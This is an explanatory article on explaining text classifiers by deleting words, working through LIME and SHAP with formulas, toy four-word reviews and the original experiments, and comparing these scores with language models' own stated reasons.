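# Explaining text classifiers by deleting words: LIME, SHAP, Anchors and the model's stated reasons

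## Word deletion and stated reasons: the basic ideas

A text classifier is a program that assigns texts labels from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for film reviews, or hateful or harmless for social media posts. People who depend on a classifier often want to know why a text got its label. A simple way to investigate is to delete a word, run the program again and see whether the result changes. Three widely used explanation methods, LIME, SHAP and Anchors, build on this experiment. Many classifiers are now large language models, which can also write out a reason for their label. The written reason doesn't always fit the results of deleting words. For example, someone may delete a word that looks important and find that the model still gives the same reason.

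### What a classifier puts out

A classifier produces a probability for each possible label. A review might get 0.93 for positive and 0.07 for negative, so the program reports positive. Here f(x) is the probability of the label under study when the text is x. Deletion methods need only this probability from the classifier. They feed in a perturbation, which is a changed copy of the text, and read f again. They usually delete whole words, although the models process tokens, which can be words or pieces of words. Masking is a similar method that replaces the word with a placeholder such as UNK.

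Language models also fit this scheme. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a post in the Mindful Modeler newsletter, treats a language model as a classifier whose labels are all the tokens in its vocabulary. In the post's example, the model is asked "Is this the Krusty Krab?" and assigns the token "No" a log probability of about −1.02, or a probability of roughly 36%, which can serve as f(x). For a film review, f(x) could be the probability of the token "positive". Some closed models don't supply these probabilities. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) had this problem with ChatGPT in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, so they told the model to write a confidence between 0 and 1 beside its label and used that number as the prediction. This measure is cruder because the number is generated text.

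A language model can give its reason before or after the label. Because it writes from left to right, the reason can influence the label only if it comes first. Huang and colleagues tried both orders on 100 sentences from film reviews, with prompts that required an importance score for every word. ChatGPT got 92% of the labels right when it gave no reason, 88% when the label came first and 85% when the reason came first. These results differ by at most seven sentences, so they are weak evidence that giving reasons makes a classifier worse. But the label-first drop, if it is real, must come from the prompt, since the model had not yet written a reason. Huang and colleagues therefore treat each prompt as a different model and compare deletion results only with reasons from the same prompt.

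### Word scores and stated reasons

We can ask which words affected the label and what reasons the model gives for it. An experimenter answers the first question by changing the text and recording f. The answer usually takes the form of attribution scores, one number per word for how much that word raised or lowered the output. The experimenter answers the second question by reading what the model wrote.

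Word deletion and stated reasons are easy to confuse because either can take the other's form. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, had language models decide whether two database records describe the same thing and, in the same response, score each word's contribution to the decision. For a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, such a response might give "D850" a score of 0.8 and "D750" a score of 0.6. These scores look like the output of a deletion method, but they are stated reasons, since no words were deleted. The prompt did not specify how to produce the scores, and when the researchers asked the models what procedure they had followed, different models gave largely inconsistent answers.

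An attribution can also look like a stated reason. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, computed attributions by perturbing the input, then inserted the top-scoring words into a fixed sentence about which tokens mattered most for the prediction. A reader could easily mistake the result for the model's own account of itself, but it is still an attribution because the words were chosen by measurement and not given by the model as its reasons.

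A stated reason is either extractive, made up of words selected from the input, or free-text, written in the model's own sentences. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of datasets of human-written explanations, illustrates both with two sentences, one about a white race dog running on a track and the other about the dog running around his yard. The correct label for the pair is "contradiction". An extractive reason would mark words in the two sentences. The free-text reason in the dataset is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard", a fact that neither sentence contains.

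An extractive reason lists the words to delete in a deletion test. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, prompts models for the label first and then for the words or phrases that mattered most to it. With a free-text reason, someone has to decide which input words the reason depends on, and the fact about race tracks has no input word to delete. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) covers only extractive reasons, largely because methods for evaluating them are established, while methods for free text are still being developed.

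### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. They illustrate the danger of confusing the two with a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but unrelated to how the program reached its prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

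Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever its answer is wrong. These highlights would soon help users do better, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but users would learn nothing from them about how the system decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human ratings nor improvements in users' performance can measure faithfulness.

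Plausibility is comparatively easy to measure. Brandl and Eberle asked four open-weight models to classify texts and cite the words that supported the label, then compared those words with the ones human annotators had marked. On English film reviews, agreement was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate agreement, and it doesn't show whether the models used the cited words to choose the label. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the models, because people who agree on a label often disagree about the reasons for it. For this reason, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object to scoring explanations against a single human reference.

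An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output, even if that output is wrong. If a classifier calls a glowing review negative because it contains the word "war", that reason is faithful but implausible, and it is very useful to whoever has to fix the classifier. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of what happened inside the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should therefore measure how faithful a method is instead of looking for counterexamples, which exist for every method.

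### Two deletion measures

The standard measures of degree come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets and metrics for extractive reasons. Let r be the words that the reason cites. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the cited words are deleted. A high value means the prediction depended on them. Sufficiency is the fall when all the other words are deleted. Despite the name, a low value is the good result, because it means the cited words were enough to sustain the prediction.

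A film review in Wiegreffe and Marasović shows why one needs both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The reviewer calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to "waste any more words on it". The first phrase is enough for a negative label, so a reason that cites only that phrase should score well on sufficiency. It should score badly on comprehensiveness, because the second phrase would remain after the deletion and still sound negative. Deleting the cited words removes all the evidence for the label only if the reason cites both phrases.

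Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores mean little without a comparison. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words of film reviews by their LIME scores, deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, and averaged the results. Comprehensiveness was 0.187, about three times the 0.058 for a random ranking of the same words. Sufficiency was 0.093 for LIME and 0.330 for the random ranking.

### Two four-word reviews

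Nobody knows a real classifier's true reasons in advance, so invented examples with known rules are helpful. Review A is "Film is not bad", and its classifier predicts positive only if "not" and "bad" are both present. Review B is "Great cast, excellent script", and its classifier predicts positive if "great" or "excellent" is present. Each classifier assigns the positive class a probability of either 1 or 0, and both reviews get 1 before any words are deleted.

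The simplest deletion method is leave-one-out, which some researchers call occlusion. It deletes each word on its own and takes the fall in the output as that word's score:

score(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

| Review | Word deleted | Text that remains | f after deletion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Film | is not bad | 1 | 0 |
| A | is | Film not bad | 1 | 0 |
| A | not | Film is bad | 0 | 1 |
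| A | bad | Film is not | 0 | 1 |
| B | Great | cast, excellent script | 1 | 0 |
| B | cast | Great, excellent script | 1 | 0 |
| B | excellent | Great cast, script | 1 | 0 |
| B | script | Great cast, excellent | 1 | 0 |

In Review A, the method finds the right words but gives each a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2 even though the output can fall by only 1. In Review B, it finds nothing, giving "great" the same score as "cast" although the rule looks for "great" and ignores "cast". Deleting either word of praise leaves the prediction unchanged because the other is still there, which is the simplest reason a deletion can have no effect.

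Scoring words one at a time assumes that each word contributes independently of the others, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out. That assumption fails in both reviews, where the effect of one word depends on whether another is present. LIME, SHAP and Anchors all remove or mask words both singly and in combination. LIME and SHAP then give each word a score, and for these two reviews their scores differ from the ones in the table. Anchors doesn't score words; it searches for a set of words whose presence is enough to keep the prediction the same.

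The word "important" is also ambiguous. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022), a case study of hate speech detection, distinguishes two meanings. A word is necessary if the prediction fails without it, and sufficient if it secures the prediction on its own. In Review A, "not" and "bad" are each necessary but not sufficient, while in Review B, "great" and "excellent" are each sufficient but not necessary. Leave-one-out measures necessity, so a score of zero correctly indicates that a word isn't necessary. People go wrong when they take the zero to mean that the classifier didn't use the word.

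The two ERASER measures have the same problem. Suppose a model labels Review B positive and cites only "great". Sufficiency is 0, the best possible value, because "great" alone still yields positive. Comprehensiveness is also 0, which DeYoung and colleagues read as a sign that the cited words had no influence. Herrewijnen and colleagues distrust removal tests for language models, but they accept that if a prediction survives the masking of its cited words, this can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation. That inference would be wrong for Review B, because "great" is one of the two words the rule checks for. The stated reason is incomplete, and adding "excellent" to it raises comprehensiveness to 1.

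Researchers were deleting words from film reviews well before language models wrote reasons. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored each word by how much erasing it changed the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative, meaning the model did better without the word. One of their networks had trouble with "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", a positive review, and erasing "skip" helped. They also trained a second model to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. On Review B, such a search would find "great" and "excellent" together, where leave-one-out finds nothing.

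Zeros are also common in real examples. When Huang and colleagues ran leave-one-out on ChatGPT, 82.6% of words scored exactly 0 under the reason-first prompt and 54.5% under the label-first prompt. The sentences averaged about 18 words, so only around three words per sentence had a measurable effect under the reason-first prompt. One review called a film one of the greatest family-oriented fantasy-adventure movies ever. ChatGPT's confidence that the review was positive fell only from 0.90 to 0.80 when the researchers cut the text to "One of the, movies". Redundant praise, as in Review B, cannot explain this, because no praise was left. Part of the explanation is probably that ChatGPT's confidence figures are coarse and rounded.

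So far all of this concerns the label. A written reason is a second output that may or may not change when a word is deleted. Suppose a language model labels Review B positive and explains that the reviewer praises the film. After "Great" is deleted, it gives the same label and explanation for "cast, excellent script". If the model really follows the rule for Review B, nothing is wrong, because the explanation is true both before and after the deletion. But it would be alarming if the model gave the same explanation for Review A and repeated it after the deletion of "not" left "Film is bad". With a real model the rule is hidden, and in either case the experimenter sees only that a word was deleted and the stated reason stayed the same. What can the experimenter learn from that?

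## LIME: fitting a linear model to texts with missing words

Leave-one-out deletes one word at a time, so it misses words that can stand in for each other, like "great" and "excellent" in Review B. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deletes many random combinations of words from the same text. It then fits a simple formula, with one number per word, that approximates the classifier's outputs on all the shortened copies. These numbers are the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) still describes deleting words as the usual way to apply LIME to text.

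### The algorithm

LIME represents each copy of the text as a row of numbers, with a 1 for each word that is present and a 0 for each word that is missing. For Review A, "Film is not bad" is (1, 1, 1, 1) and "Film is bad" is (1, 1, 0, 1). The classifier never receives these rows, so the explanation can be about words even if the classifier uses word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader.

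LIME generates many random rows of 0s and 1s, turns each one back into text by deleting the words marked 0, and runs the classifier on the result. Each run gives the output f(z) for a row z. This works with any classifier. Using 5,000 altered copies of the text, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one label from a language model with the same number of copies takes 5,000 runs of the model.

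Some copies count for more than others. LIME gives each copy a weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the original text x and the copy, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. This is the "local" part of the name. A classifier may follow very complicated rules over all possible texts, and LIME only tries to describe what it does near this one.

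LIME then fits a linear model, g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d, with one score w for each of the d words and a constant b. It chooses the numbers that make

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over all the copies. A large error on a copy close to the original costs the most.

Three hundred scores are hard to read, so LIME limits the explanation to K words. Finding the best K words would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues chose them with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes most scores to zero, and then fitted the scores again using only those words. According to its documentation, the released LIME package instead defaults to adding words one at a time for explanations of up to six words. For longer explanations, it fits a model to all the words and keeps those with the largest scores. A word left out of the explanation may still have had some effect.

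If the linear model fits well, people can use it to predict how deleting words will change the classifier's output. In an example from a post that accompanies the LIME code, a random forest assigns a message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME scores the words "Host" and "NNTP" at 0.14 and 0.12, so deleting both should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. According to the post, the actual probability is close to that.

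### How the text version samples and weights

The 2016 description leaves open some details that affect the scores. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out mathematically what the released text version computes. For each copy of a text with d distinct words, LIME picks a number s from 1 to d, all equally likely, then picks s of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them.

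Heavy deletions are therefore as common as light ones, and on average slightly more than half of the distinct words are missing. For a review with 30 distinct words, about one copy in 30 lacks just a single word. For a four-word review, a quarter of the copies are empty. Most copies don't read like English, which is why *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write the copies instead.

The text version measures distance by the angle between the two rows of ones and zeros (the cosine distance). Since the row for the original text is all ones, the weight simplifies to

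π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²))

where ν is the bandwidth, which plays the role of σ. The defaults are ν = 0.25 and 5,000 copies. At this bandwidth, a copy that lacks a quarter of the words has a weight of 0.87. The weight is 0.50 when half the words are missing, 0.14 when three quarters are missing and 0.0003 when nothing is left. So the empty copies hardly matter at the default setting, but texts with half their words missing matter a lot.

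This formula distinguishes copies only by s/d, the fraction of distinct words that LIME removed. "Film is bad" and "is not bad" each lack one word of Review A, so they get the same weight, although removing "not" reverses the review's meaning and removing "film" barely changes it. SHAP can use the same kind of regression with a different set of weights.

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and the choice can matter a great deal. In one experiment, with the same classifier and text, the score for the word "came" changed from negative (evidence against the prediction) at a bandwidth of about 0.1 to positive (evidence for it) above 0.2. The documentation of ELI5, a package with its own version of LIME, also warns that changing the neighbourhood size can produce opposite explanations. In *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier analysis of LIME for tabular data,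 Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) found that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features.

Still, not every score is arbitrary. Mardaoui and Garreau explained a small decision tree that checks a restaurant review for the word "food" and, if it is absent, for "about" and "everything" together. The words had the same order of importance at bandwidths of 0.05 and 0.35. It seems safer to trust LIME's ranking of the most important words than the sign of a small score.

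The scores also vary from run to run because the copies are random. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this instability among LIME's main limitations, along with the difficulty of tuning the bandwidth. Using more copies reduces the instability but takes more computing time. Mardaoui and Garreau proved that the scores settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows. Their proof requires an extremely large number of copies, but far fewer were enough in practice. When they ran LIME 100 times on the same review, 5,000 copies gave scores close to the predicted values, while 50 copies gave scores that varied widely. More copies don't solve the bandwidth problem, because the fixed values depend on the bandwidth.

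### Scores for the two reviews

Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for these fixed values makes it possible to calculate what LIME would give for Reviews A and B. The arithmetic is simplest when the bandwidth is extremely large, so that every copy has a weight of 1, and when LIME scores every word instead of selecting K of them. Let m be the average output over all the copies. Let m(w) be the same average, except that copies without the word w count as 0. For a text with four distinct words, the formula becomes

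score(w) = −(6/5) · m + (22/5) · m(w) − (2/5) · [sum of m(v) over the other three words v]

In Review A, the classifier predicts positive only if both "not" and "bad" are present. Three shortened copies satisfy this rule. "Is not bad" and "Film not bad" each make up 1/16 of the copies and "not bad" makes up 1/24, for a total of 1/6. So m is 1/6, and m(not) and m(bad) are also 1/6, because both words are present whenever the output is 1. "Film" is present in only one of the three copies, so m(Film) is 1/16, and the same goes for "is". Then

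score(not) = −(6/5)(1/6) + (22/5)(1/6) − (2/5)(1/6 + 1/16 + 1/16) = 5/12

score(Film) = −(6/5)(1/6) + (22/5)(1/16) − (2/5)(1/6 + 1/6 + 1/16) = −1/12

By symmetry, "bad" also gets 5/12 and "is" also gets −1/12.

We can find Review B's LIME scores using those from Review A. Mardaoui and Garreau show that if a model is the sum of two simpler models, its LIME scores are the sums of theirs. The rule "great or excellent" equals a check for "great" plus a check for "excellent", minus a check for both together. A check for a single word gives that word a score of 1 and all other words 0. The check for both words is the rule from Review A with different words, so it gives 5/12 to each of them and −1/12 to the rest. "Great" therefore scores 1 + 0 − 5/12 = 7/12, and "cast" scores 0 + 0 + 1/12 = 1/12.

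The last column of the table gives the scores from the same general formula at the default bandwidth.

| Review | Words | Leave-one-out | LIME, very large bandwidth | LIME, default bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | not, bad | 1 | 5/12 (0.42) | 0.64 |
| A | Film, is | 0 | −1/12 (−0.08) | −0.08 |
| B | Great, excellent | 0 | 7/12 (0.58) | 0.36 |
| B | cast, script | 0 | 1/12 (0.08) | 0.08 |

LIME finds the two words of praise that leave-one-out missed. Many of its copies lack "excellent", and in those copies the label depends on "great". But the scores don't predict the effect of deleting "great" from the full review. Subtracting its score of 7/12 from 1 gives a probability of 5/12, but the actual probability stays at 1. In Review A, subtracting 5/12 for "not" gives a probability of 7/12, but the actual probability is 0.

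With a very large bandwidth, LIME even ranks "great" in Review B above "not" in Review A, although deleting "not" changes the label and deleting "great" doesn't. The default bandwidth reverses that order. A smaller bandwidth gives relatively more weight to copies with few deletions, so the scores move towards the leave-one-out values. At very small bandwidths, the scores mostly describe the effect of deleting a word from a nearly complete text, whereas at very large ones they describe the word's average effect when many other words are missing too.

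An experimenter who used LIME's scores to choose a word to delete from Review B would pick "great" or "excellent". If the model's label and stated reason stayed the same after the deletion, that would not count against either LIME or the model.

The scores for "Film" and "cast" are harder to defend, since neither rule uses those words. In Review A, the output is 1 for exactly one sixth of the copies with "Film" and one sixth of those without it. But copies with "Film" have lost fewer words on average, so they're more likely to contain "not" and "bad". Because those two words have positive scores, the linear model would predict too many positive labels for copies with "Film" if the negative score for "Film" didn't cancel this out.

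For tabular data, LIME provably gives a score of 0 to features the model doesn't use. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove the same for text, and Reviews A and B are counterexamples. The problem mostly disappears in longer texts. For a review with 30 distinct words, classified by the rule from Review A, the formula for a very large bandwidth would give about 0.499 each to "not" and "bad" and about −0.001 to every other word.

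Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that when a classifier is highly non-linear even near the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They proposed measuring the fit and showing it to the user. The released package returns two checks of the fit, neither of which is visible in the highlighted words. One is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear model accounts for. It would be 0.63 for Review A and 0.79 for Review B at a very large bandwidth. The other is the linear model's own prediction for the original text. It should be close to 1 for both reviews, but it is 7/12 for Review A and 17/12 for Review B, and the second is too large to be a probability.

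### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on classifiers whose workings they could inspect. They trained decision trees and sparse logistic regressions (linear models with few non-zero weights) to label reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative. Each classifier could use at most ten words from any one review, and the researchers knew which ones it used. LIME then named up to ten words per review. On average, these included more than 90% of the words the classifier had used, for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews.

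They compared this with a greedy method that removes the most influential word, then the next, until the label changes. The greedy method did much worse on decision trees because removing a single word often had no effect, as in Review B.

This is good evidence that LIME can find redundant words, but the test was easy in two respects. It measured only how many of the right words LIME found. If a prediction depended on four words, LIME could list all four along with six irrelevant ones and still get a perfect score. The classifiers also used only bags of words, which record the words in a text and ignore their order. LIME's rows of ones and zeros record almost the same information, whereas a language model responds to much more, including word order.

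In the better-known experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in old internet discussion groups. It classified 94.0% of the test messages correctly. But LIME's explanation for one message highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Even without the headers, the classifier relied on the names of people who posted often.

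To find out how much this mattered, the researchers collected 819 web pages about each subject. They also trained a second classifier on a version of the messages from which they had manually removed many of the misleading features.

| Classifier | Accuracy on test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would get 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little about religion that applied elsewhere. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would still have picked it. The explanation that exposed the problem was faithful to the classifier but implausible.

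Ribeiro and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. The workers, who weren't experts in machine learning, each saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages, with six words per explanation. Four groups of 100 workers each did a different version of the task. The explanations came from either LIME or the greedy method, and the researchers chose the messages either at random or with an algorithm that looks for a varied set of explanations covering the most important words. Workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four versions. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with messages chosen by the algorithm than with random ones.

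The greedy explanations also worked, so part of the success comes from showing people influential words, whichever method finds them. It's unclear how well the workers would have done by reading the messages alone, because every group saw explanations.

A smaller experiment with photographs did include such a comparison. The researchers deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. This change seems too large to be explained by a second look at the same photographs, though that may have helped some students.

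In another experiment, workers repaired the original newsgroup classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explanations, each containing ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, once for each person, and passed each new version to five more people. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved over the rounds, although the workers never saw those pages. Each person took an average of 3.6 minutes per round, so the three rounds behind each classifier took under 11 minutes. When the algorithm chose the messages, workers removed 200 words on average, and at least half of them agreed on 174 of those.

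These experiments support using LIME to find individual words that a classifier shouldn't rely on. Headers and names are well suited to this because each is a separate word that can be present or absent, and is obviously irrelevant.

### Behaviour that no word accounts for

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that some behaviour doesn't fit this format. For images, LIME uses patches of similar pixels instead of words. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", a list of which patches are present or absent can't explain the label, because the sepia tone covers the entire photograph.

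Texts have many properties like this, including word order. "Good acting, not a bad script" and "Bad acting, not a good script" contain exactly the same words but express opposite opinions. LIME removes words but never moves them, so its copies don't show the effect of a different order. It may give "not" a high score in both reviews, but that score doesn't show that the label depends on which words follow "not".

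Tone is at least as difficult for LIME to capture. If a reviewer writes "What a treat, three more hours of this", a capable language model may recognise the sarcasm and label the review negative. The sarcasm comes from the contrast between the parts of the sentence, but LIME can only divide the prediction among individual words such as "treat", "three" and "hours".

The same goes for conclusions that a reader has to draw, like the one about the race track and the yard. A language model might label the one-sentence review "I have never checked my watch so often" as negative and explain that the reviewer was bored. LIME would probably highlight "watch" and "often". Those scores would be consistent with the stated reason but wouldn't confirm it, since a classifier that had merely learned to associate "watch" with bad reviews could produce the same ones.

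## SHAP: dividing a prediction among the words

LIME's scores for Review A depend on the bandwidth and include small values for "Film" and "is", which the classifier ignores. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, has no bandwidth and gives those two words exactly 0. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the words, and the winnings are the difference between the classifier's output for the full text and its output with every word absent.

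### Adding the words in every order

A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added to the text. The words go in one at a time, starting from an empty text, and the average covers every possible order. The order can change a word's effect. In Review A, "not" raises the output from 0 to 1 if "bad" is already there and does nothing otherwise.

Let v(S) be the output when only the words in the set S are present. For a text of M words,

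score(w) = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with w) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out w, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before w.

For now, we treat an absent word as deleted. The four words of Review A have 24 possible orders. "Not" follows "bad" in 12 of them, so its score is 12/24, or 1/2. "Bad" also scores 1/2, for the same reason. "Film" and "is" never change the output, so they score 0.

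In Review B, whichever of "great" and "excellent" is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2, while "cast" and "script" get 0. SHAP therefore gives the same scores for both reviews, although one classifier needs both of its key words to output 1 and the other needs only one.

### Three properties and a theorem

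Lundberg and Lee average over orders because, they argue, no other way of scoring words combines three properties that people would want.

The first is local accuracy, which requires the scores plus the output for the empty text to equal the output for the full text. Leave-one-out fails this test for both reviews, with totals of 2 and 0 instead of 1.

Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets a score of 0. It doesn't cover words in the text that the classifier ignores, which get 0 because every difference in the formula is 0.

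Consistency means that if classifier B responds to a word at least as strongly as classifier A does, whichever other words are present, the word's score must be at least as high for B as for A.

Lundberg and Lee considered all methods, including LIME, that explain an output as a constant plus one number per word. They proved that only the Shapley values satisfy all three properties, building on a proof that Peyton Young published in 1985.

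*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), a shorter paper from the year before, also listed symmetry, which requires equal scores for two words that contribute equally. The theorem needs symmetry, although the 2017 paper treats it as redundant. Suppose someone always adds the words of Review B in reading order. "Great" then gets 1 and the other words get 0. These scores add up correctly, and they are consistent because each score is a single fixed difference, which cannot fall if all the differences rise. Only symmetry rules them out, since "great" and "excellent" contribute equally to the classifier's output but get different scores. Adding symmetry is a small repair, as few people would want scores that depend on which word of praise comes first.

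### Kernel SHAP: the same scores from a regression

Lundberg and Lee also found a way to get Shapley values out of LIME's machinery. Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of linear formula to shortened copies of the text and minimises the same weighted sum of squared errors. It doesn't limit the explanation to K words, and it weights the copies differently. A copy z that keeps k of the M words has the weight

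π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of different copies that keep k words. For the full text and the empty one, the denominator is 0 and the weight is infinite. The linear formula therefore has to match the classifier exactly on those two copies, which is how the regression achieves local accuracy. In practice, the software builds these two conditions into the formula before fitting it.

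For a four-word review, the weights are 1/4 for copies with one or three words and 1/8 for copies with two. Fitting Review A with these weights gives 1/2 for "not" and "bad" and 0 for the other two words, the same values as averaging over orders. The formula doesn't match the classifier on the eight copies that contain exactly one of the two key words, where it gives 1/2 instead of 0.

LIME's weights fall steadily as more words go missing, but SHAP gives a copy with a certain number of words left the same weight as a copy with that number missing. For a 30-word review, the copies with one word left have the same total weight as the copies with one word missing, and nearly eight times the total weight of the copies with half the words missing. SHAP's scores are less "local" than LIME's because they depend as much on how the classifier treats almost empty texts as on how it treats almost complete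 ones.

The choice of weights can change whether a feature appears to raise or lower the prediction. When Lundberg and Lee explained a decision tree that used ten features, one feature appeared to raise the prediction under one weighting and lower it under the other. In tests on decision trees, the regression also needed fewer runs of the model than sampling orders at random to reach the same accuracy, because every run helps to estimate all the scores.

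### What counts as an absent word

The formula uses v(S), the classifier's output when some words are absent. Deleting those words is only one way to obtain it. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the words that remain. For "Film is not ___", this means filling the gap with "bad", "good", "funny" and so on, each as often as it would occur there, and averaging the classifier's outputs.

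Doing this properly requires a good model of which words go together, so Lundberg and Lee describe two simplifications. The first assumes that words are independent and fills the gap without regard to its neighbours, which could produce "Film is not Tuesday". The second assumes that the classifier is linear, so it needs to run only once, with an average value for the missing inputs. But there is no average word, so software for text inserts a placeholder instead.

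The text masker in the current SHAP library replaces hidden tokens with the mask token of the model's tokenizer, or with an ellipsis if the tokenizer has none. A setting can collapse a run of hidden tokens into a single placeholder, so that Review A without "not" and "bad" becomes "Film is …" instead of "Film is … …". The masker returns one masked text for each combination of hidden tokens, and according to the documentation, "there is no expectation averaging". Users therefore get Shapley values for the model's output on texts with placeholders, rather than for the expected output in the definition.

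The scores can depend heavily on the removal rule. Suppose a classifier labels a news item "Africa" whenever it contains the word "Faso", and the item mentions Burkina Faso. If absent words are deleted, "Faso" gets 1 and "Burkina" gets 0. The result changes if we use the expected output given the words present. "Faso" almost always follows "Burkina", so the expected output is already close to 1 when "Burkina" is the only word present. The two words then get about 1/2 each, although the classifier never checks for "Burkina".

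Both sets of scores are Shapley values and satisfy every property in the theorem. Lundberg and Lee state the theorem "for a given simplified input mapping", which here means a given removal rule. The theorem fixes the scores once someone has picked a rule, but it doesn't help with picking one. The right choice seems to depend on the question. Deletion shows which words the program responds to, whereas the expected output shows how much each word would help someone predict the label. Deletion seems better for checking whether a stated reason is faithful, though it gives the model broken sentences.

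The total that SHAP divides up also depends on the rule for removing words. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.93 probability of being positive. If it gives a row of placeholders 0.50, the words share the difference, 0.43. If it gives a blank text 0.20, they share 0.73. The probability for the placeholders or the blank text reveals little about the review, but it may affect every word's score.

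The uniqueness theorem is weaker support for SHAP than it first appears, because SHAP fixes the weights but leaves open what it means for a word to be "absent". Both SHAP and LIME need a rule for removing words. LIME also requires someone to choose a bandwidth, so SHAP has one fewer arbitrary choice.

### The number of runs

A text of M words has 2 to the power M possible copies, since each word is either present or absent. That is 16 for a four-word review and more than a billion for a 30-word review. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), a study of how adjectives affect language models, scored 100 adjectives. Computing exact values was infeasible, so the study used Kernel SHAP to estimate them from a sample of combinations.

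The SHAP library can also save runs by grouping the words in a tree. The SHAP documentation calls this the partition explainer, and for text the masker supplies the tree by default. Suppose the tree for Review A pairs "Film" with "is" and "not" with "bad". Only orders that keep each pair together count, which leaves 8 of the 24. Game theorists call the resulting averages Owen values. According to SHAP's *Exact explainer* page, the runs needed to compute them exactly grow with the square of the word count if the tree is balanced. For 30 words, that means roughly 900 runs instead of a billion.

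Owen values aren't always equal to Shapley values. If a review has three words of praise, any one of which is enough for a positive label, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. If two of these words are in one half of the tree and the third is in the other, their Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The documentation presents this as an advantage for words that belong together, because the group receives the credit it would have had as a single unit. But it also means a word's score can depend on its neighbours in the tree.

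When the user allows only a few runs, the partition explainer may stop before it reaches single words. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* page, from an older copy of the documentation, the credit then stays with a group of words, which suits text because the group is a continuous stretch. Stopping early could even improve the explanation of Review A, because "not bad" would get 1 as a phrase, which is closer to the classifier's rule than 1/2 for each word. This works only because the two words are next to each other.

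### Different rules with the same scores

A third classifier might add 0.5 to the probability for each of two key words it finds. SHAP gives each of these words 1/2, the same scores as in reviews A and B, but here the scores describe the rule exactly.

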